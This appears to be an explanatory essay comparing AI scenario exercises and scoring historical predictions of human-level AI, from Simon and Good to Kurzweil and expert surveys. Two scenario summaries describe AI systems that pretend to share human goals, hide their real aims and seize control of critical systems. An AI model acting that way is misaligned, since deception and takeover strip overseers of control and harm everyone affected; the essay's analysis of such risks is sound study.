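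Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team cut the number by ruling out pairs and triplets of answers. For example, it assumed that the US and China would not begin an all-out race unless AI could automate AI research, and that rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations. The team sorted the rest into about ten storylines, took comments from 20 experts with no direct ties to industry, and settled on five scenarios, each with two endings.

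| Scenario | What happens to AI progress | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | It runs short of good data and money | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Agents become very capable but still need human oversight, and a few companies dominate | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident leads governments to restrict it | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
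| Arms Race | The US and China compete for superhuman AI | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The team cut some futures for reasons other than plausibility. It left out the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also considered a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. This is the closest the study comes to the sudden jump that Yudkowsky once argued for. The team left it out of the nine questions because it thought its main effect would be to raise the chance of AI systems with the wrong goals. The final set therefore includes an intelligence explosion that takes several years, but no sudden one.

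Self-improvement also occurs in scenarios other than Take-off. In Arms Race, Özcan and colleagues describe AI-driven research that puts the US on course for superhuman systems before 2029, until a crisis over Taiwan ends in either war or a truce. In Diplomacy, the automation of research advances quickly until an incident and the political reaction slow it down. Both interruptions are what Chalmers calls defeaters, the first a disaster and the second deliberate prevention. In Plateau, by contrast, progress falters before AI can do much of the research, so the self-improvement loop never really starts.

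### What the explosion scenario assumes

Take-off begins in 2025, when companies shift computing power from serving customers to automating their own research. By mid-2026 AI agents have doubled the pace of algorithmic development, but overall innovation has risen only 1.5-fold because the companies don't have enough chips to run many more experiments at once. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this bottleneck.

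In this scenario, the pace of research triples in 2027. The companies then train agents on exhaustive records of past work, until the agents can predict which experiments are worth running. By the summer of 2028 two companies, one American and one Chinese, have almost fully automated their research, and the Chinese company releases superintelligent agents early in 2029. By 2030 AI systems are running whole organisations, with people approving their recommendations.

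The crucial step in Take-off is that better judgement makes up for scarce experiments. Özcan and colleagues assume that the training succeeds. That is legitimate in a scenario, but it is the first assumption to examine when judging whether Take-off is realistic.

The story also depends on enormous investments paying off, the US and Chinese governments backing their leading companies, and competition pushing safety work aside. An intelligence explosion could happen without some of these, so Take-off as written is less likely than an intelligence explosion in general. If each of its four main assumptions had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%. In practice they would tend to occur together, since a company whose AI was speeding up research would find it easier to attract money and political support, but the combination would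 still be less likely than any one of them alone.

The scenario's numbers are rough and don't fully agree with one another. Its written assumptions include more than fivefold annual growth in the computing used for training, but the Centre for Future Generations uses a factor of 3.5 for its charts and lowers it over time. Even at a constant 3.5, the centre's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations for the largest training run of 2024 would reach only about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2028, while leading models in the story pass 10²⁹ by that summer. The centre describes its estimates as illustrations and recommends comparing trends across scenarios instead of relying on single figures. It derived the estimates largely from the narratives, so they aren't independent evidence for them.

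The two endings share every event up to early 2030. In The Cognitive Revolution, the AI systems still broadly serve human welfare. Global economic growth reaches double digits, most countries introduce a basic income, and people eventually choose to slow down and decide what kind of future they want. In Loss of Control, most of the systems have only been pretending to share human goals. They seize power in early 2032 and build a successor that represents a compromise among their conflicting aims. The endings differ in whether Good's proviso about a docile machine holds, and before 2030 the developers have no reliable way to tell which ending they are heading for.

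### Policies that hold up in all five

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* lists 20 policies for Europe that its evaluators expect to perform well in every scenario. They began with more than 40 and rated each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five futures. Each evaluator also picked a top ten. Six of the final 20 are marked as very urgent:

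- unify the EU's capital markets
- hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay
- create zones where companies can build data centres quickly
- use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- fund research on making AI models harder to misuse
- invest in basic AI safety science

Unified capital markets show how the test works. In Plateau, easier access to capital would help European firms put existing AI to use, though the need would be less urgent. In Big AI and Arms Race, it would help Europe pay for alternatives to foreign systems, and in Diplomacy it would give European negotiators more to offer. In Take-off, Europe would have to raise money very fast, and it could not build the necessary capacity once the acceleration had begun.

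This is a sensible argument for acting early, but the selection method works against policies that matter only in a take-off. The centre says it gave priority to robust and tractable measures over highly scenario-specific ones. For example, one policy might be worth 3 points in each of the five futures, and another 10 points in Take-off and nothing in the others. Averaging the five results gives the first policy 3 points and the second 2. But that average treats each future as having a 20% chance, and the second policy is better if a take-off has more than a 30% chance. Requiring a policy to do well in all five futures puts specialised measures at an even greater disadvantage.

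Half of the 20 policies are not specific to AI. Europe might well want better capital markets or a less fragmented single market even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. These policies are therefore safe choices, but a government could adopt much of the list and still have no plan for an intelligence explosion.

### The official exercises

The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. It now scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, having separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. The scenarios differ in how much AI contributes to its own improvement. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it automates a large share of that research, but returns diminish as chips and good data run short. Take-Off is the only scenario in which automated research sets off "rapid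 recursive improvements". The office has in effect covered both sides of the dispute about returns to research without trying to settle it.

The OECD's exercise is organised more simply, by the speed of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. According to The Northlines, the experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress, and the paper concludes that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four. The OECD says this work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also allows for a range of outcomes by 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, the latter if AI begins to speed up AI research.

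| Exercise | Date | Horizon | Futures | Likelihoods | Fastest future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | July 2025 | 2029 to 2032, with one epilogue to 2196 | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off | Considered, then left out | AI takes over its own development; superintelligent agents by 2029 |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | February 2026 | 2030 | Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues, Accelerates | Evidence too weak to discount any | Progress accelerates |
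| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Outside the scope | Automated AI research; AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 |

The slow scenarios have changed more than the fast ones. In the Plateau scenario of 2025, AI agents still make basic errors and lose track during long tasks. In the UK's Slow Burn, written a year later, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Even the lowest capability score in the UK set represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. The early part of Plateau also fits events poorly. In it, money for large data centres becomes harder to find by early 2026, but the Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more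 than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level of capability than the Plateau team imagined.

The two take-offs differ most in their economics. In the UK scenario, growth returns to post-war boom levels by 2030, while Özcan and colleagues have the world economy growing at double-digit rates in the early 2030s. Part of the gap comes from timing, since robots have had longer to spread in the second scenario. But a finance ministry would need very different plans for the two, so it would learn little from the word "take-off".

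The UK set also has no take-off that goes well. In the first version, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the Government Office for Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because most of the experts it consulted thought policy intervention was necessary. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 for balance, but that is a future of steady progress. In the set's one Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its real goals and gains control of critical systems. The office also leaves UK government intervention out of every scenario so that officials can test policies against them. These choices are reasonable for a stress test, but an official who read only this set could conclude that rapid self-improvement and loss of control always go together. The two endings of the other Take-off show that this assumption isn't necessary.

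### Economists and general futurists

Economists have produced simpler exercises. Anton Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, compares three scenarios: business as usual, human-level AI in 20 years, and human-level AI in five. The scenarios concern how soon machines could do all human work and what that would mean for wages, so they don't depend on an intelligence explosion.

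Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr (2025) charted possible paths for US income per person in *Advances in AI Will Boost Productivity, Living Standards over Time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. On one path, a benign "singularity" (their term) solves the problem of scarcity. On another, malevolent machines drive humanity extinct and income falls to zero. Both paths were hypothetical, and their shapes were not derived from a model. The chart attracted attention because a central bank had published it, but Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. They thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade.

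The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, included general AI in its three *Work/Technology 2050* scenarios in 2019. In one, governments fail to anticipate general AI, and unemployment leads to political turmoil. In the most hopeful, people no longer need jobs to live and can choose how to spend their time. The scenarios mainly concern how societies adapt to machines that can do most work. These outcomes would be possible whether such machines came from runaway self-improvement or decades of ordinary research.

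### Whether a list of futures implies equal odds

None of the three exercises in the table claims that its scenarios are equally likely, though a reader who sees them side by side may assume so. The UK set has five scenarios grouped into three trajectories, so equal odds would give a take-off 20% if one counted scenarios and 33% if one counted trajectories. The OECD's four futures would give acceleration 25%. These differences come entirely from how each team divided up the possibilities.

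The Government Office for Science defends leaving out probabilities by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown and, in its view, more data or calculation cannot resolve the uncertainty. It adds that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each, in which case their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The Centre for Future Generations' argument is more practical. It wants policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it, rather than about which path is more probable.

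These are good reasons not to assign a probability to a whole story, since any detailed narrative is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. They are weaker reasons for saying nothing about broad questions, such as whether AI will triple the speed of AI research by 2030. Forecasters regularly give probabilities for events like that. A government choosing between two expensive policies also needs at least a rough ranking of which futures are likelier, and Wynne and Derr showed that such a ranking can be given in words.

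The exercises also contain judgements about likelihood, despite their stated approach. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes among its main lessons that non-disruptive futures "are unlikely". The UK office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, but in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the top. If the office believes this finding, it must consider Open Frontier less likely than the more concentrated futures, and saying so would help officials.

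The exercises also overlap in people and methods, so several reports with a fast branch don't amount to several independent judgements that a take-off is plausible. Hobbs and Docherty, who are listed first on the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' study. That study's advisers included Tom Davidson and Anson Ho, whose estimates of returns to research inform the theory of take-off, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the detailed scenario *AI 2027*. Several more advisers came from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, whose own *AI National Security Scenarios* came from work with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. The UK office and the Centre for Future Generations used the same method of combining and discarding uncertainties.

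A scenario is easier to check when it includes measurable steps. The UK office advises officials to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future they were approaching. The threefold speed-up in AI research is one such marker, and Take-off gives two earlier ones for mid-2026, a doubled pace of algorithmic development and a 1.5-fold rise in overall innovation. AI companies could compare both figures with their own records. If algorithmic work sped up while overall progress barely changed, that would suggest the shortage of experiments was holding the loop back, as it does in the scenario's account of 2026.

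## Dated predictions by scientists and futurists, checked

The teams behind the scenario exercises mostly declined to say how likely each future was. Individual scientists and futurists have been bolder, and some of their deadlines passed half a century ago. So far, no machine has matched people at every kind of task by any of the well-known dates that have passed. Machines have since beaten the world chess champion, proved new theorems and passed for human in conversation, but mostly decades later than predicted. Predictions that machines would never do these things were also wrong. The first systems to do them fell far short of the general intelligence that many researchers had thought they would need.

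### Deadlines from 1957 to 1993

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Simon had delivered the paper as a banquet speech in November 1957, so the deadline was late 1967. None of the four predictions had clearly come true by then.

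Simon told his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letters O and A apart, another could prove mathematical theorems, and several could play chess at a basic level. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions and notes that a computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov over six games.

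The music prediction is harder to score. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon said a competent judge had found the results "aesthetically interesting", so on a generous reading the prediction had nearly come true before he made it. A stricter test would require critics to agree on what counts as considerable value, and they don't agree on that even for human composers.

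Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Writers often date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their originals for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and quotes the rest of the passage. In it, Simon says people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He was describing what machines would be technically able to do, and still expected plenty of human jobs. His technical claim was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong for much physical work.

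Good gave several dates besides the "twentieth century" of his 1965 paper. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he estimated that the explosive development of science would come in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

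The most extravagant deadline may not be genuine. In a *Life* article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this wishful and asked for 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation at the time and later called it made up.

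Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe Minsky's denial of the quotation in Darrach's *Life* article. Darrach described watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor and search the rooms, but Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That deadline passed in the 1990s, so he was too optimistic even without the *Life* quotation.

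The roboticist Hans Moravec based his dates on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a humanlike computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers passed the mark soon after 2000 and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed it in the late 2010s, both earlier than he predicted. Neither advance produced a machine with a person's general abilities. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, a prediction that remains open until 2038.

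Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine. If someone builds one before 2030, Vinge's defenders could still argue that the means existed in 2023.

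| Prediction | Wording or content | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Questioners have at most a 70% chance of spotting the machine after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; met by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed; met in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; met in 1996 at the earliest |
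| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Too vague to date |
| Simon, 1960 | "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed; still unmet |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive development in science: "my guess … is 1978" | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
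| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973–1978 | Missed, if he said it |
| Kurzweil, 1980s | A computer defeats the world chess champion | 1998 | Met in 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Not yet due |
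| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" | 2023; 2030 at the latest | No such machine by 2023; 2030 not yet due |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

### Milestones that took less than general intelligence

Chess was so important in these early predictions because some researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a version of this view as late as 1979, when he guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and interests beyond chess. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. By 1997 the milestone had lost most of the significance that Simon and Newell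 had given it.

Theorem-proving went the same way at first. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer's help that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the argument and the machine only worked through the cases. A better candidate for fulfilling the prediction came in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s. William McCune had built EQP to search for proofs of this kind, and it could do nothing else.

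In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model as *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. According to The Next Web, they include a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. If a few of the major results hold up, even a strict judge would have to accept that a computer has produced the kind of theorem Simon and Newell predicted, 59 years after their deadline. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to decide whether it is important.

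Turing's test turned out to be easier to pass than its reputation suggests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions the figure was 36%, still above the 30% threshold Turing set for 2000. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen 23% of the time, only 7 percentage points below that threshold.

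A short conversation measures how well a program imitates casual human chat. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it adopted a persona, which added nothing to its knowledge, so the score is little evidence of whether it could do most intellectual work. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 concerns a longer test with expert questioners, which would be much harder.

### Predictions that machines never would

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. In 1965 he mocked computer chess and wrote that no program could play even at amateur level. Two years later Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five case studies. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have found Dreyfus's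 criticism persuasive in the 1960s, though he can't be sure. Dreyfus was broadly right that the field had underestimated its problems, though chess was an unlucky example.

David Levy, a chess master, made a more careful negative prediction in 1968, when he bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but in 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. Darrach wrongly predicted in 1970 that Mac Hack would probably "master the masters" in four or five years.

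The sceptics did worse on Go. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the game, which has far more possible moves than chess, but it took only 19. Specialists were closer but still too pessimistic shortly before it happened. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a win over a top player without a handicap might be ten years away. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

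Writing about machine translation in 1960, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to see that the pen in "The box was in the pen" was a child's enclosure. A reader knows this from the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd that anyone could give a machine an encyclopaedia of such facts. He was right that the task required this knowledge, but language models now handle such sentences routinely because they pick up the facts from enormous amounts of text. A US advisory committee made a safer claim in 1966, correctly saying that machine translation of general scientific text was not in "immediate prospect".

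These cases may make sceptics look worse than they were. A prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right, so every settled "never" prediction is a failure. Levy could win his bet because it had a deadline. Anyone who said in 1957 that computers would not be chess champions by 1967 was also right, but few people collect such predictions.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Expertise in the particular technology did not make predictions more accurate, and general technical expertise helped only a little, if at all. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions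 of the technology itself. This is a reason for caution about the singularity scenario, which is of interest mostly for the effects it predicts.

### Kurzweil's record, by his own count and by others'

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than anyone else in this field. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he mostly meant that the prediction would come true within a year or two.

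Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sought independent grades for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on Less Wrong and Reddit. Nine took part, each marking statements in a different random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group took part through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 judgements.

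| Graders | Year described | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | Not separated here |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

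The first row comes from figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, and the last from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Most of the remaining answers in the volunteers' rows are "cannot decide", which makes up roughly one in ten of all answers there.

Kurzweil's main defence is that he wrote about decades, so critics should not mark him down for being a few years out. This explains little of the disagreement, because only 12 of the 127 predictions he counts as successes needed the extra time. Most of the disagreement is about the 115 he considers entirely correct.

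Whether many of Kurzweil's predictions came true depends on how one reads a common word. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and graded this correct partly because people carried iPods and wore jackets with special pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, which is true if music players and cameras count as computers. He predicted that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and marked this essentially correct by counting each core of a processor as a separate computer. A reader could accept any one of these readings, but Kurzweil's grades repeatedly depend on generous ones.

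The volunteers may instead have graded too harshly. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that they might not have known how widely some technologies had spread by 2009, while Kurzweil, who follows technology closely, might have overestimated it. Unclear wording also counts against a forecaster when strangers do the grading, because most misreadings turn a prediction into a false one.

The three different totals also show that a score depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Suppose Kurzweil made one bold claim and three others that would be true only if the first was. If the first failed, he would have one miss or four, depending on whether the grader counted the claims together or separately. In one passage he predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement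 false and the second true, so the passage earned half marks even though its only correct prediction was that local roads would change little.

It is also unclear what score would be good. Armstrong considered even 30% well above chance, because many of the statements were specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". That seems fair, but nobody asked other people in 1999 to judge the same statements, so there is no score to compare with his. Some of the statements were easy, including the 2019 statement that assessors rated most accurate, which was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

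His worst failures for 2019 involved virtual reality. Five statements were plainly false according to every assessor who judged them, and all five concerned convincing artificial images or sensations, such as phone calls in which the other person seems to be physically present. His predictions about software held up better. Speech recognition and translation apps, for example, did arrive, though late. A few other predictions came true for reasons he had not foreseen, such as remote teaching and meetings, which became the norm for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic.

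Some readers think Kurzweil is right about the direction but early by about ten years. Others think change takes about twice as long as he expects. For a 1999 prediction about 2029, the first rule gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Neither rule fits progress in conversation very well, since programs were already passing five-minute Turing tests in 2025.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

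Kurzweil's better results with software fit a pattern from an earlier generation of futurists. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "okay" or better.

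About 45% of the predictions passed. The rate was about 80% in computers and communication, but no higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields. The panel's highest-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated lowest. Albright suggested that steady improvement in chips may have made computing more predictable. The wording probably helped too, since many different outcomes would count as "pervasive business use of computers", whereas months of human hibernation is one specific outcome.

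Kahn and Wiener were much too confident on the most natural reading of their text. They wrote that, according to "a responsible opinion", each innovation was very likely to succeed, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checks what they meant against the book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which had odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were even more likely. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous, because they also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

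Accurate forecasts about computing in general don't mean that forecasts of human-level AI are reliable. Kahn and Wiener could rely on a steady trend in cost and on engineers who knew roughly what to do next, whereas Simon and Newell were predicting discoveries about thinking that nobody had yet made.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked beyond famous examples in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the date with a 50% probability where there was one. He counted predictions of somewhat weaker or stronger machines as predictions of human-level AI, which adds noise.

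The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Predictions most often fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A date that far ahead suits predictors because it makes their work seem relevant now but will probably arrive after they have retired. Armstrong and Sotala regarded the cluster as only weak evidence that people choose dates for this reason.

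Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts predicted no differently from laypeople, and many people have repeated this. The conclusion rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that this was an error.

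Armstrong then sorted the data by the predictors' actual fields:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the numbers in each are small. People who worked on general AI were the most optimistic, which could mean that they knew more or that optimists choose that job. Every group except "everyone else" still tended to pick a date 10 to 25 years away.

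Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed and found a very similar spread of horizons. They took this as a sign that newer predictions might contain the same mistakes. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1965 prediction that AI was a century away could not be among the failures. The comparison would be fairer if it covered every prediction from the early decades, including those with distant dates.

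According to the Maes-Garreau law, forecast dates are optimistic because people predict that a life-saving technology will arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT looked at colleagues' public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to fall around each predictor's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, called this pattern a "law" in 2007 and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

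Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Of these, 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, an eleven-year window would also have contained 22% of them. The Maes-Garreau law therefore fails as a general rule about AI predictions. It might still hold for the narrower group that Maes looked at, since a person can expect human-level AI without expecting it to save anyone's life.

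### Which predictions survive, and how people word them

Even the larger database is a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These people often read one another's work, so similar dates may reflect mutual influence more than independent judgement.

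Someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has little reason to publish a date, and journalists are unlikely to quote one. Some early forecasts were cautious, however. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study that expected machines to do little military thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed about 15 years for a period of partnership between people and computers, then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". Neither statement has become a famous failed prediction, but ranges this wide are almost no help in planning.

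A prediction is much easier to score if the people involved settle the terms beforehand. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did this in 2002, when they made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each, so the computer will have to imitate a person for far longer than GPT-4.5 did. But Kurzweil said in 2010 that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

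## Expert surveys and forecasting panels, and how they scored

Since the 1960s, researchers have combined many people's forecasts about AI to reduce the influence of any one optimist or pessimist, but this has not produced reliable dates. A 1964 panel's date for machines with very high IQ scores was more than thirty years too early. Forecasters in 2022 gave low odds to mathematical results that AI systems achieved within three years. Large surveys of AI researchers now put human-level AI in the 2040s, but the date shifts by decades when the question is about occupations instead of tasks.

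### RAND's panel of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe an exercise at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that looked up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Each respondent belonged to one of six panels, including one on automation.

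Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. This keeps eloquent or eminent people from dominating the discussion. In the first of four rounds, panellists suggested developments that might occur. In the second, they estimated how likely each one was in various periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist thought a development had an even chance of happening. They reported the median year and the quartiles, the dates between which the middle half of the answers fell. In the last two rounds, panellists saw where the majority stood, and those who disagreed could give reasons.

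One item on the automation panel's list, computing machines becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth", came close to describing a singularity. At least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that vague wording was causing some of the disagreement, so they changed the item to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median date was then 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to answer printed questions. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

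The panel therefore agreed partly because it answered an easier question, since a machine could score 150 on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence anywhere.

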